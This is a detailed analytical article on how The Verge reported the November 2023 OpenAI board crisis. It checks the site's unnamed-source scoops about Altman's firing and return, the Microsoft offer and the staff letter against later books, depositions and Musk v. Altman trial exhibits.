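# The Verge's Reporting on the November 2023 OpenAI Board Crisis

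## The firing, the reporters and the later record

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later Altman had the job back, and most of the directors who had voted to fire him were leaving the board. During those five days the American technology news site The Verge published a series of scoops about the negotiations, nearly all from unnamed sources. Readers had to take the scoops on trust at the time, but they can now check much of the reporting against interviews with participants, books by two journalists, and private messages and sworn testimony about that week that came out in court through a lawsuit by Elon Musk.

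### A board without shareholders

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit to raise the billions of dollars it expected to spend on computing power. OpenAI (2019) said the nonprofit's board would control the company, whose first duty would be to the OpenAI Charter. The Charter is a statement of principles about building artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can outdo people at most economically valuable work) for everyone's benefit. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their stake for the first round, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Investors also signed documents accepting that the mission came first, even if they lost everything they had put in. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

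Microsoft invested $13 billion on these terms and got no seat on the board. Shareholders can normally vote directors out, but Confino (2023) explained in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that OpenAI's investors could not. They did have less formal leverage, since Microsoft supplied the computing OpenAI ran on and could in principle withhold it.

The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that each director of a nonprofit owes it fiduciary duties, the legal obligations of someone who acts on another's behalf. The firm thought OpenAI's structure and its public promises to humanity may have complicated the duty of loyalty when the board decided about Altman. Still, nobody seriously disputed the board's power to act. The bylaws even let a majority of directors remove a fellow director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting.

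After three resignations earlier in 2023, the board had six members, including Altman and Greg Brockman, who was OpenAI's president and the board's chairman. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Those four, the "old board", were a majority and could act without anyone else's consent.

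OpenAI replaced this structure in October 2025, so current descriptions of the company do not match how it was set up during the crisis. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit is now a foundation that owns 26 percent of the business and appoints its directors, while Microsoft owns roughly 27 percent. Investors hold ordinary stock, with no cap on what they can earn.

### The firing and the days after it

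In the announcement that OpenAI (2023) published on Friday 17 November, the old board wrote that after "a deliberative review process" it had found that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It said this had hindered the directors in doing their job and that they no longer had confidence in his leadership. The board gave no example, and most of the later argument over motives, in The Verge and elsewhere, grew out of that omission.

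Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim CEO while the board looked for a permanent one. The board also announced that Brockman would step down as chairman but stay at the company. He quit within hours. According to Confino, he had not known in advance about the meeting to fire Altman. Microsoft heard the news "a minute" before the rest of the world, according to *OpenAI chaos*, Axios' timeline of the week.

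In Pacific time, the events ran as follows:

- Friday 17 November: the old board fires Altman and makes Murati interim CEO; Brockman resigns.
- Saturday 18 November: The Verge reports that the old board is talking to Altman about a return; a 5PM deadline passes without a deal.
- Sunday 19 November: the old board picks Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, as the next interim CEO; Microsoft then announces that it is hiring Altman and Brockman.
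- Monday 20 November: most of OpenAI's employees sign the staff letter, threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the old board resigns and Altman returns; Sutskever publicly regrets his part in the firing.
- Tuesday 21 November: talks continue, and just after 10PM OpenAI announces an agreement in principle for Altman's return.
- Wednesday 22 November: the East Coast wakes to the deal; that night Reuters and The Information, a technology news site, report on an OpenAI research result called Q*, and a new dispute begins over why the board acted.

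The agreement named an initial board of three: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only member who stayed on from the previous board. Altman formally returned as chief executive on 29 November, when OpenAI also said that Microsoft would get an observer who could attend board meetings but not vote.

Dates in other accounts are sometimes off by a day. The Tuesday night announcement came after midnight in New York, so *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (Gordon, 2023) reports it under a time stamp of 1:51 AM on the 22nd. Axios lists Microsoft's hiring of Altman under 19 November and Shear's appointment under the 20th, which reverses their order. The Verge had the news about Shear by 9:21 PM Pacific time on Sunday the 19th.

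### How The Verge covered it

Nilay Patel, the editor-in-chief, and Alex Heath, a deputy editor, broke most of The Verge's exclusives on the crisis. In January 2023, Heath had started a paid newsletter about the strategies of the largest technology companies and the people running them (Ahmed, 2023, *The Verge debuts new tech newsletter led by Heath*).

Their colleagues also covered the crisis. Tom Warren had long covered Microsoft, so he was well placed when Altman seemed to be going there. Jacob Kastrenakes, who wrote the main article on the staff letter with Warren, oversaw the news team, according to The Verge's announcement of his promotion in March 2024. Richard Lawler had been senior news editor since 2021, according to his Verge staff page, and spent much of the crisis relaying other outlets' reporting.

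The Verge ran a page called *Turmoil at OpenAI*, where its staff posted updates of a paragraph or so as news came in. The posts mixed original reporting with news from other outlets. Over the first weekend, Heath reported, citing several sources, that employees were posting heart emoji to show the board who would follow Altman out, while Wes Davis relayed stories from The Information, Axios and The New York Times. The Verge's full articles also included other outlets' reporting. *The deal to bring Sam Altman back to OpenAI has fallen apart* (2023) credits The Information with first reporting Shear's appointment, so that item does not count for or against Patel and Heath's own reporting.

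The Verge also rewrote articles after publishing them. The clearest case is Patel and Heath's Saturday scoop, *OpenAI board in discussions with Sam Altman to return as CEO* (The Verge, 2023). The first version opened with the news of the talks and one source's remark that Altman was "ambivalent" about coming back. The next paragraph described OpenAI as in free fall without him. Reuters picked the story up early. *OpenAI board in discussions with Sam Altman to return as CEO* (Kaur, 2023) is time-stamped 4:57 PM and reports only the talks.

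A later version adds a paragraph between those two, in which a source close to Altman says that the board had agreed in principle to resign, had "since waffled", and had missed a 5PM Pacific deadline. The paragraph has no timestamp, but it cannot have been in the article that Reuters saw, because 4:57 PM in any continental US time zone is before that deadline.

Two notes at the foot of the later version are timestamped. At 11:50AM on Sunday, The Verge added that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had told employees on Saturday night that the company was "optimistic" about Altman's return. At 9:21PM, it added that the deal had fallen apart and that Shear was taking over, so the article ends with the failure of talks that its headline describes as in progress. The Verge also made smaller changes without noting them. In the earlier version, Altman and Brockman had been talking to "friends"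 about starting another company. The later version has "friends and investors", which makes the threat to leave look more serious.

Under The Verge's *Ethics Statement*, editors must note each update at the bottom of the story, with the time and a description of the change. The two Sunday notes follow this rule, but the "waffled" paragraph, as it now stands, does not. A citation of The Verge for 18 November may therefore refer either to several people saying that talks were under way or to one person on Altman's side saying, later that day, that the directors had agreed to leave.

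Other newsrooms seem to have worked the same way. *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO* (Robison, 2023) still has a photo caption that describes Murati as planning to rehire Altman, presumably left over from an earlier version.

### What the sourcing phrases mean

"People familiar with the matter" means that more than one person with knowledge of events spoke to the reporters, but it doesn't show whose side they were on. In the Saturday article, one of them described how Altman felt about returning and what changes he would want, which suggests that this person was one of Altman's allies or close to them.

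The Verge will not describe a company's communications staff, speaking officially, as "a source familiar". The rule dates from two years before the crisis, when Patel tightened the site's terms for dealing with public relations people (Tsai, 2021, *On “On Background”*). Talking Biz News quoted his complaint that companies used such conversations to put out their view "without being accountable for it". The rule does not cover investors, lawyers or friends. In November 2023 people in all three groups had a stake in the outcome, so the same complaint could apply to them.

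"A source close to Altman" is more useful because it reveals an allegiance. Such a person could know at first hand what Altman wanted and what deadline he had set, but Altman's camp could learn what the four directors had agreed among themselves only through the negotiations. The camp also stood to gain if employees and investors believed that the directors were about to give way. The claim could still be true, but it needs support from the directors' side, and the Saturday article has none. OpenAI's spokesperson did not respond to The Verge, and Microsoft's declined to comment.

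Sometimes readers learned even less about the sources. *Turmoil at OpenAI*, by Porter, Heath and Patel, covered the days from Sunday onwards. Patel's posts there often attribute information only with "we're told", so readers can't tell even how many sources he had.

The Verge's wording was not always neutral either. Patel and Heath began their article on Altman's return, in the passage Gruber (2023) quoted, by calling the firing "an attempted boardroom coup", although the directors had the authority to fire him. The *Ethics Statement* lists Khosla Ventures among the investors in Vox Media, The Verge's parent company, and OpenAI named the same firm as one of its own investors in 2019. The Verge says Vox Media's investors have no influence over what it publishes, and the OpenAI articles give no sign of such influence.

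### The later record

OpenAI commissioned the first formal inquiry into the firing, an outside review that Altman accepted as part of the deal for his return. The law firm WilmerHale finished it in March 2024. Its lawyers could question people and read documents that reporters couldn't reach, but their client was a company that Altman was running again, and OpenAI published only a summary of the conclusions.

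Toner gave her account in May 2024, in an interview on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She had taken part in the decision and could describe the directors' reasoning firsthand, but she also had reason to defend her vote and was not under oath.

Two books followed in May 2025. Keach Hagey, a reporter at The Wall Street Journal, wrote *The Optimist*, a biography of Altman, who gave her interviews for it. Karen Hao, a journalist who had reported on OpenAI for years, wrote *Empire of AI*, a much more critical history, without the company's cooperation. Writers can be easier on subjects who cooperate and harder on those who don't, so a claim is more credible when both books support it. Their agreement with The Verge is weaker evidence when all three relied on unnamed sources, because the same person may have talked to all of them.

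The remaining evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*. Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and later started a competing AI company, xAI. He first sued in February 2024 and brought the case in federal court that August, accusing OpenAI and its leaders of giving up the nonprofit's mission for profit. By April 2026 he was also asking for Altman's removal from OpenAI's board. His lawyers therefore had a strong incentive to bring out evidence of dishonesty, which OpenAI's lawyers had a strong incentive to play down.

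Sutskever gave a deposition, which is sworn testimony before trial, in October 2025. Few people knew more about the firing. Before the vote, he had written the Sutskever memo, a 52-page document of complaints about Altman, and sent it to the three independent directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. But he had also changed sides within three days of the vote, and by the time he testified he was running his own AI company, so he had reasons to slant his account in more than one direction.

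Jury selection began on 27 April 2026 and testimony ran into mid-May. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was among the witnesses. On 18 May the jury decided for OpenAI and Altman, finding that Musk had sued too late.

The trial exhibits are more useful than the testimony for checking The Verge's reporting. The witnesses were recalling a frantic week two and a half years later, with reputations at stake. The exhibits include messages sent during the talks, often timestamped, so a message from Saturday afternoon can be compared directly with a story published that evening. However, the lawyers chose the exhibits to argue about whether a promise to a charity had been broken, and they had no particular reason to include everything about who offered what to whom that weekend.

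## The weekend talks over Altman's return

Some of the claims in Patel and Heath's Saturday scoop were much better sourced than others. Several people told The Verge about the talks, but only one described Altman as "ambivalent" and said he would want significant governance changes. The most dramatic claim, that the board had agreed in principle to resign and then wavered past a 5PM deadline, came from the one source close to Altman.

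Other newsrooms did not always separate The Verge's own findings from its source's claims. Reuters repeated only the news of the talks, but Oreskovic (2023), in *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup*, wrote in Fortune that The Verge had reported that the board agreed "in principle" to resign and then "waffled". Oreskovic left out that this account came from someone on Altman's side, so it reads as The Verge's own finding.

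The Verge's competitors reported more about the pressure behind the talks, and Lawler gathered their reports on The Verge's live page. Bloomberg reported that Nadella had promised to support Altman whatever he did next. According to The Wall Street Journal, Microsoft and Thrive Capital, OpenAI's second-largest shareholder, were helping to organise the effort to bring him back. Forbes reported that some investors were considering a plan to make the board's position untenable: senior researchers would revolt, Microsoft would withhold cloud computing credits, and investors might sue. Oreskovic noted that The New York Times had three unnamed sources who said Altman and Brockman were pitching a new AI company to investors.

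Patel and Heath took the talks as a sign that OpenAI was in free fall without Altman. The other reports suggest that some of the people who wanted him back were also considering ways to speed up the company's decline.

### The call on Saturday morning

The claim that the two sides were talking has held up well. The New York Times interviewed more than 25 people for *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a December 2023 reconstruction reprinted by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. It reported that D'Angelo and McCauley phoned Altman just before 8AM on Saturday and asked for help stabilising the company. The directors were rattled after a Friday afternoon meeting at which OpenAI's executives had threatened to leave unless the board resigned that night. Customers were also considering switching to rivals, and Google was trying to hire away OpenAI's best people.

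Altman has given a similar account, but one in which the board more clearly wanted him back. In an interview with Heath on 29 November, Altman said that some board members had called him on Saturday morning to ask if he would be "up for talking about it". Heath asked whether the board had asked him to come back, and Altman said, "Yeah." The following month he told the comedian Trevor Noah that "a couple of the board members" had called, the Los Angeles Times (2023) reported. A request to run the company again differs somewhat from a request to help stabilise it, and Altman had an obvious reason to prefer the first version.

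A private message from Altman is better evidence than either interview. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026), by The Verge's AI reporter, describes 78 texts that he and Murati exchanged over 14 hours at the end of the weekend, which are among the exhibits in *Musk v. Altman*. In one, Altman asked why the board had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". This is still only Altman's word, but he had little reason to invent the claim for Murati, who had dealt with the same directors all weekend, and her reply, as Field quoted it, did not dispute it.

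The claim that Altman was "ambivalent" had only one source, but he has since confirmed most of it. He told Heath that his first reaction was defiance, and told Noah that he had "really complicated feelings". At the trial he testified that he was angry and hurt and at first did not want to go back, according to the Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California. Altman told Heath that it took "a few minutes" to get over his emotions, but The Verge's source still described him as ambivalent on Saturday afternoon, hours after the call. Altman may have later understated how long he hesitated. It also suited him for the directors to read that he was ambivalent while they were bargaining with him.

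Altman wanted governance changes, as The Verge's source said. The Verge's article did not mention that the directors wanted them too. According to the Times reconstruction, they wanted new board members who could control Altman.

### Whether the directors agreed to resign

Bloomberg came closest to confirming The Verge's most dramatic claim. On Sunday, Chang, Ludlow and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse* that the board had "agreed in principle to step down" but was refusing to do so officially. This may not be independent confirmation. The sentence has no attribution, and elsewhere the article relies on unnamed people familiar with the negotiations, so Bloomberg's reporters may have spoken to The Verge's source, or to someone who had heard the same thing from the same camp.

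The Times gave a more conditional account, in which Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo spent Sunday in meetings and were open to Altman's return if the two sides could agree on new board members. Altman's camp suggested candidates including Penny Pritzker, a former US commerce secretary, and Diane Greene, a founder of the software company VMware, but the two sides could not agree. Patel also posted on Sunday afternoon that the choice of replacements seemed to be the sticking point.

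A conditional offer would explain both versions. If the directors said they would leave once they had acceptable successors, someone on Altman's side could fairly call that an agreement in principle. That person would then see waffling when the board was still in place at 5PM, even if, in the directors' view, their condition had not been met. This is a guess, but it fits the evidence better than the board breaking a firm promise.

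The directors' own statements do not settle whether they agreed to resign. Robison (2023) reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* that Toner described an OpenAI lawyer pressing her to resign immediately. That confirms the demand but not that she or anyone else accepted it. The jury in *Musk v. Altman* watched parts of McCauley's deposition. The Piedmont Exedra's account of those parts covers her doubts about Altman and her view of the board's oversight but does not mention an agreement to resign. D'Angelo did much of the bargaining, but the descriptions of his part in it come from other people. When Murati told a Microsoft executive on Monday that the board was close to resigning, he replied, "For real this time?" His reply hints that Altman's allies had been too optimistic before.

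Patel and Heath did not repeat the claim when the talks failed. Their Sunday night article, *Sam Altman isn’t coming back to OpenAI* (2023), cites multiple sources who said the board had "refused to step down". It mentions the missed deadline, but not the agreement in principle that supposedly came before it.

### Deadlines and heart emojis

The Saturday article gave 5PM as the time by which many employees "were set to resign", but did not say who had set the deadline. The Sunday night article attributed it to "Altman's camp". The directors had therefore only declined to meet their opponents' timetable, which makes them seem less disorganised than the Saturday article alone would.

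Patel reported a second 5PM deadline on Sunday, again from a source close to Altman. This one was "meant to be a hard deadline", after which things would take "a different path". The Times reconstruction mentions neither 5PM deadline. It reports that Altman and his allies told the directors to resign by 10AM on Sunday or everyone would leave.

These accounts need not conflict, because the directors faced a series of ultimatums. The first came on Friday, when executives demanded that the directors resign that night. At 4:30AM on Monday, a frightened employee phoned D'Angelo and said the company would collapse unless he left the board within 30 minutes. The Verge reported two of at least five deadlines. All of them passed without the mass departure Altman's side had threatened, and Altman later told Heath that OpenAI had not lost a single employee. The source close to Altman was right about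 the "different path", though. Within hours of the Sunday deadline, the board had chosen Shear, and Microsoft had announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman.

On Saturday evening, Altman posted on X that he loved the OpenAI team "so much", and employees began reposting him with heart emojis. At first The Verge did not know what the hearts meant. Patel wrote that night that everyone had assumed Altman was coming back, but that there was still no deal and "we still don't know exactly what all that meant".

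Heath's sources explained the next day that the hearts were a message to the board about who would leave with Altman. The Times reporters also treated the exchange as tactical, writing that Altman posted "to capitalize on the board's vulnerability" and that Murati and dozens of employees answered with hearts. Heath's reading therefore plausibly describes what the organisers intended. It doesn't establish that everyone who posted a heart had decided to resign, since employees could join in on Saturday night without giving anything up. The staff letter two days later was a much clearer commitment.

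### Shear's appointment

The first version of The Verge's article on Shear relied entirely on The Information, which had broken the news. In the later version, Patel and Heath also cited a person familiar with the matter. Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* cited its own source. Shear then confirmed the news on X, writing that he had received a call that day, thought about the offer for "just a few hours" and accepted.

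Altman and Murati texted each other during the negotiations that same evening. Altman asked Murati to "indicate directionally good or bad", adding that Nadella and others were anxious. "Directionally very bad," she answered. (The exchange became a popular joke online during the trial (Fortune, 2026).) Altman asked to join the meeting, but Murati told him that the board did not want him there. He offered to "just walk away if that helps". She said that the directors wanted a new chief executive in place that night, and when he asked who, she called Shear a "rando twitch guy".

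Field put the start of this exchange at around 2:30AM on Monday. That cannot be Pacific time, because Altman did not yet know who would replace Murati when it began, and The Verge had published Shear's name by 9:21PM on Sunday. If the exhibit uses Universal Time, which is eight hours ahead of California in November, the exchange began at about 6:30PM on Sunday. That would be an hour and a half after the second deadline and would match the Times reporters' statement that the directors told Murati about Shear that evening.

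The texts also suggest that The Verge's explanation of why the talks failed was incomplete. Patel and Heath wrote that Shear's appointment came after the board "refused to step down and let Altman return". But Altman told Murati that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration", and that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it would not work. So at least one possible compromise failed because Altman's side rejected it. The Times also reported disputes that the article missed, over whether Altman should rejoin the board and whether a law firm should review his leadership.

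The threat of resignations also did not have the effect that The Verge's sources seem to have expected. When Altman asked whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter, Murati answered that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits". She was summarising people she disagreed with, but according to the Times reconstruction, Toner had told the executives something similar on Friday, saying that destroying the company "could be consistent with the board's mission".

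### The search and the Anthropic talks

While they talked to Altman, the directors were looking for someone else to run OpenAI. Hagey wrote in *The Optimist* that they had counted on Murati to calm employees during the search for a permanent chief executive, but she led a revolt against them. By Saturday she had told them she could no longer be interim CEO. The Times reporters described the search for another interim CEO as "insurance" in case the talks with Altman broke down.

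The Verge relied on other outlets for news of the board's search for a chief executive. On Sunday, Patel cited a Bloomberg report that directors were seeking a replacement for Murati while she was trying to rehire Altman and Brockman. On Monday, Lawler cited a report by The Information that Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of the software platform GitHub, and Alex Wang, chief executive of the data company Scale AI, had turned down the job before Shear took it.

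Lawler later added another report from The Information, that the directors had approached Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, about running OpenAI and had proposed merging the two companies. Sutskever confirmed under oath in October 2025 that merger talks took place on the Saturday or Sunday. He did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. He remembered a call on which Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, and he said the talks ended very quickly.

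Sutskever testified that he was "very unhappy" about the proposal, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive", with Toner, as he recalled, the most supportive. His ranking deserves some caution because he was describing colleagues he had broken with, two years afterwards, but this does not cast doubt on whether the talks took place.

"Waffled" therefore seems a poor description of what the board was doing, since it suggests indecision about a single offer. The directors were weighing Altman's return against a new chief executive and, briefly, a merger. Altman judged them more harshly. In an interview published over a year later, he told Bloomberg that Shear's appointment was "real deception" and had made him angrier than anything else in the whole period, Quartz reported. His anger is understandable if the directors had been telling him all weekend that they wanted him back. But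 he was keeping his own options open too. The Times reported that he and Nadella had discussed a move to Microsoft on Saturday, during the talks with the board.

### Whose story it was

Critics of the coverage argued that Altman's side shaped the story. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, put much of the blame on the directors. In *OpenAI's alignment problem*, he argued that their silence, along with coordinated posts on X by Altman and his allies, had made Altman the story's "protagonist and hero". Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who followed the crisis closely, put more of the blame on Altman's allies. In *OpenAI #12*, written in 2025, he said that the two sides had fought largely "through control of the public narrative", and that Altman's allies had misleadingly called the firing a coup.

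Both were writing about more than The Verge, but its weekend coverage fits the complaint. By Saturday, for example, The Verge was calling the firing a coup, without quotation marks. An employee had shouted the word at the directors on Friday, according to the Times reconstruction. McCauley testified that directors heard Altman and Brockman were phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup".

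In The Verge's defence, Patel and Heath labelled their source for the agreement to resign as "close to Altman", and Patel did the same for the Sunday deadline. Readers who know the conventions can learn a lot from such labels. The programmer Simon Willison explained many of these conventions that week in *Deciphering clues in a news article to understand how it was reported* (2023), using a New York Times article on the crisis. Reporters also cannot quote people who will not talk, and OpenAI's outside lawyer had advised the directors to limit what they said in public. Hagey wrote that the directors felt unable to reveal how much of their evidence had come from Murati.

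This defence works for the scoop itself, but less well for The Verge's later coverage, which in less than a day was stating a claim from one of Altman's allies as fact. Patel's post on Saturday about the missed deadline began, with no attribution, "The OpenAI board is waffling on resigning". By the next morning, the update at the foot of the article listed the waffling among the things "we learned", and Davis wrote in a summary for readers catching up that the board "has been waffling".

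The "multiple sources" behind a claim may not be independent. Willison noted that reporters ideally confirm a claim with people who don't know each other. That was hard to do on Saturday, when more than two dozen of Altman's supporters were working from his house. Several of them could have given The Verge the same account because they had just heard it from one another.

The Saturday article records requests for comment only to the two companies' spokespeople and mentions no attempt to reach the four directors individually. OpenAI's press office was a poor substitute for the directors because the executives running the company, including Murati and Kwon, were pressing the board to resign. It was possible to find people who knew the directors' plans, since Bloomberg's report on the search for a new chief executive cited "a person with direct knowledge" of it.

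## The Microsoft offer, the staff letter and the new board

Late on Sunday 19 November, after the old board had chosen Shear, *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (Nadella, 2023) announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft "together with colleagues" to lead a new AI research team. Nadella began by saying that Microsoft remained committed to OpenAI and looked forward to getting to know Shear. In The Verge on Monday, Warren likened the move to an acquisition, while Heath and Patel reported that it might never happen.

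### Acquisition or holding pattern

Warren noted on The Verge's live page that Altman would be a chief executive inside Microsoft, a title the company usually reserves for the heads of big divisions, such as Microsoft Gaming, or of companies it has bought, such as LinkedIn and GitHub. He took the title as a sign that Microsoft was "treating this like a big acquisition", and made clear that this was his own interpretation.

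Warren later reported that Altman was missing from Microsoft's corporate directory. Multiple sources told him Altman was still marked there as an OpenAI guest. This is weak evidence that the hiring was in doubt, since Microsoft had announced it late on a Sunday night and may not have done the paperwork yet. Warren still wrote as if Altman would start work.

Heath and Patel had stronger evidence in *Sam Altman is still trying to return as OpenAI CEO* (2023), which cited multiple sources who said that Altman and Brockman would still go back to OpenAI if the directors who had fired Altman stepped aside. Sources with direct knowledge of the situation called Microsoft's announcement a "holding pattern". According to the article, Microsoft had needed some resolution before the stock market opened on Monday. Unlike the Saturday scoop, the article states that The Verge asked D'Angelo, McCauley and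 Toner for comment. None had responded.

The first version, published before Nadella's interviews with CNBC and Bloomberg TV, already said that the move "isn't a done deal", so Heath and Patel were not just interpreting his remarks. On CNBC, Jon Fortt asked him whether Altman and OpenAI's staff would join Microsoft. Nadella said that was for OpenAI's board, management and employees to choose, and that he was "open to both options". Fortune reported that he wanted Altman and Brockman to have "a fantastic home if they’re not going to be in OpenAI". When Emily Chang of Bloomberg TV asked who would be running OpenAI the next day, he laughed and said he would leave that to OpenAI and its board. He probably would not have answered this way if he had thought the hiring was settled.

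### What Microsoft had prepared

Microsoft started work on its offer before the weekend talks failed. At 8:25PM on Saturday, Nadella sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer, according to court filings that GeekWire examined. Smith had the papers ready for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file them as soon as the state office in Washington opened on Monday. He wrote that Microsoft was "ready to go if that’s the direction we need to head", and Altman replied "kk".

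Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had put the cost of absorbing OpenAI's team at about $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and the equity they had not yet received. Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*, cited a figure of up to $29 billion from Nadella's trial testimony. Either way, Warren was right that Microsoft was planning something on the scale of a big acquisition.

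But Nadella said in his deposition that hiring Altman's team "was definitely not my preferred thing", though better than watching them go to a competitor. At the trial in May 2026, he said that Microsoft had "wanted to hang on to the band" and that he had been trying to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or xAI (Courthouse News, 2026). His testimony supports the "holding pattern" report, but he had good reason to describe the offer as defensive, because Musk had accused Microsoft, a defendant in the case, of helping OpenAI betray its charitable mission.

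Private messages from that Monday are better evidence, because the people writing them were not addressing a jury. Early that morning, hours after Nadella's announcement, Murati texted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that the board was close to resigning. "For real this time?" he asked. "It seems so," Murati replied, adding that Sutskever had signed "our petition", Field reported. Both still expected, or at least hoped for, a change of board at OpenAI. Later that morning Murati asked Nadella for a public statement of support for the team, so that they would not lose researchers "to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Musk.

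Altman first described joining Microsoft as a decision and later as a fallback. On Tuesday night he wrote that he had "decided to join msft on sun evening" because it was clearly the best path for him and the team. That sounds firm, but he was thanking Microsoft at the time. Eight days later, in the memos to employees (Altman and Taylor, 2023), he wrote that Microsoft had been ready to take everyone in "if we couldn’t achieve our primary goal". The second description fits the messages better. "Holding pattern" was accurate, as long as readers didn't take it to mean that Microsoft was bluffing.

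The offer also put pressure on the old board. California Insider (2026) reported Toner's testimony that Microsoft's willingness to hire Altman, Brockman and everyone else at OpenAI "changed the calculus for us" about how best to serve the nonprofit's mission. On Friday she had been willing to contemplate OpenAI's destruction, but by Monday, if the staff walked out, its researchers would probably continue their work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have no control over them.

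### The staff letter

The Verge's report on the staff letter, *Hundreds of OpenAI employees threaten to resign and join Microsoft* (Kastrenakes and Warren, 2023), credited WIRED and the journalist Kara Swisher with breaking the news. The signatories demanded that the board reinstate Altman and Brockman and then resign. They accused the directors of having "undermined our mission and company" and rejected the idea that OpenAI had been moving too fast to be safe. CBS News (2023) quoted a harsher passage, in which employees said they could not work with people who "lack competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees".

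According to the letter, Microsoft had assured employees that the new subsidiary had jobs for all of them. Kastrenakes and Warren sensibly added "assuming they're correct", since they had only the employees' word for it. Warren reported that by Tuesday Scott had publicly confirmed the offer and promised to match OpenAI's pay.

Kastrenakes and Warren were less careful about the threat itself. They wrote that employees "will leave" if the board did not give in, but WIRED's *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* (2023) reported that the signatories said they "may quit". Even the sentence about Microsoft that Kastrenakes and Warren quoted left the signatories the option of staying, since it ends with "should we choose to join".

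Kastrenakes and Warren first reported that more than 500 employees had signed the letter, out of a staff that Swisher put at 700. At 12:15PM Eastern time they added a figure from Lilian Weng, a safety leader at OpenAI, who had posted that 650 of 770 employees (about 84 percent) had signed by shortly after 11AM. WIRED's count later passed 730, and Field put the final figure at more than 750, or about 97 percent. The Verge's numbers were therefore sound when it published them, except for Swisher's low estimate of the total staff, which stayed in the article above the update.

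Kastrenakes and Warren also wrongly thought that the letter was written before Sunday night's events, and that it might therefore have come too late. But the signatories complained that the board had replaced Murati, and they mentioned the Microsoft subsidiary, so they must have finished the text after both announcements. An earlier draft may well have existed, since Altman had asked Murati by text on Sunday about sending the employees' letter to the board.

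His question also shows that the letter was not purely a staff initiative. Altman was at least discussing when to use it, and Murati was the first to sign. In *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, Shontell (2023) wrote that she understood one of OpenAI's venture capital investors had helped draft it, but she did not name the firm or say how she knew. Kastrenakes and Warren could not have seen the texts, but they did not ask in their article who had organised the letter.

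The Verge wrote that, "bizarrely," Sutskever had signed the staff letter, threatening to leave unless a board that included him resigned. Heath and Patel explained that afternoon that, with Sutskever's change of sides, Altman needed only two of the three remaining directors to change their minds.

### Why employees signed

Many employees stood to lose money if Altman did not return. Thrive Capital and possibly other investors had offered to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The sale was due to close in early December, but the buyers had not yet sent the money, and Shontell judged the sale "as good as dead" without Altman. The research firm SemiAnalysis (2023), in *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI’s Core Team*, estimated that key employees' stakes would have been worth more than $10 million each. Kastrenakes and Warren do not mention the sale, so their readers saw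 only the employees' stated reasons.

Those reasons may still have been sincere. A December 2023 Bloomberg article, carried by BNN Bloomberg (2023), linked the signatures to the board's failure to explain the firing. One person told Bloomberg that the directors who wanted Altman out had not expected so many employees to rally to him so fast. An employee who had heard no good reason for the firing and was about to lose a large payout because of it had two reasons to sign, and the public evidence does not show which mattered more. Microsoft's promise to match pay probably explains less, since most employees had signed before Scott made it public.

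Nobody found out how many employees would have left. In June 2026, Murati said OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly, according to the Chinese news site iFeng (2026), which cited Bloomberg. She had led the effort to bring Altman back, so she was also defending her own choice.

### Choosing the new directors

On Tuesday 21 November, Patel posted that Altman was still negotiating, that Shear was helping to mediate the talks (a point Patel credited to Bloomberg), and that everyone, including the board, was "trying to be reasonable". Patel also wrote that Microsoft "appears to have receded from the situation", although Nadella "remains in the mix".

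Although Microsoft had receded from public view, Altman was messaging Nadella, Scott and Smith that same day to ask which new directors they would accept. GeekWire first reported these messages from a version with most of the names blacked out, and later obtained one that revealed many of them (GeekWire, 2026). Scott objected to Diane Greene, who had once run Google's cloud business, with a "strong, strong no". Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, dropped out of consideration after Nadella pointed to his ties to Amazon. Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, the former chief executive of the Gates Foundation.

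At the trial, Musk's lawyers presented the messages as proof that Microsoft influenced a charity's board without having any formal role in it. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that he had objected to Greene and Gordon because of their links to competitors, but that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion and the board could have ignored it. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that Microsoft proposed 13 or 14 people, none of whom was on the initial board.

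Microsoft evidently found it easier to keep people off the board than to get them onto it. Altman's own camp had suggested Greene on Sunday, but she never joined. The messages do not prove that Scott's objection was the reason, but Altman was unlikely to push for someone his main ally had rejected so firmly.

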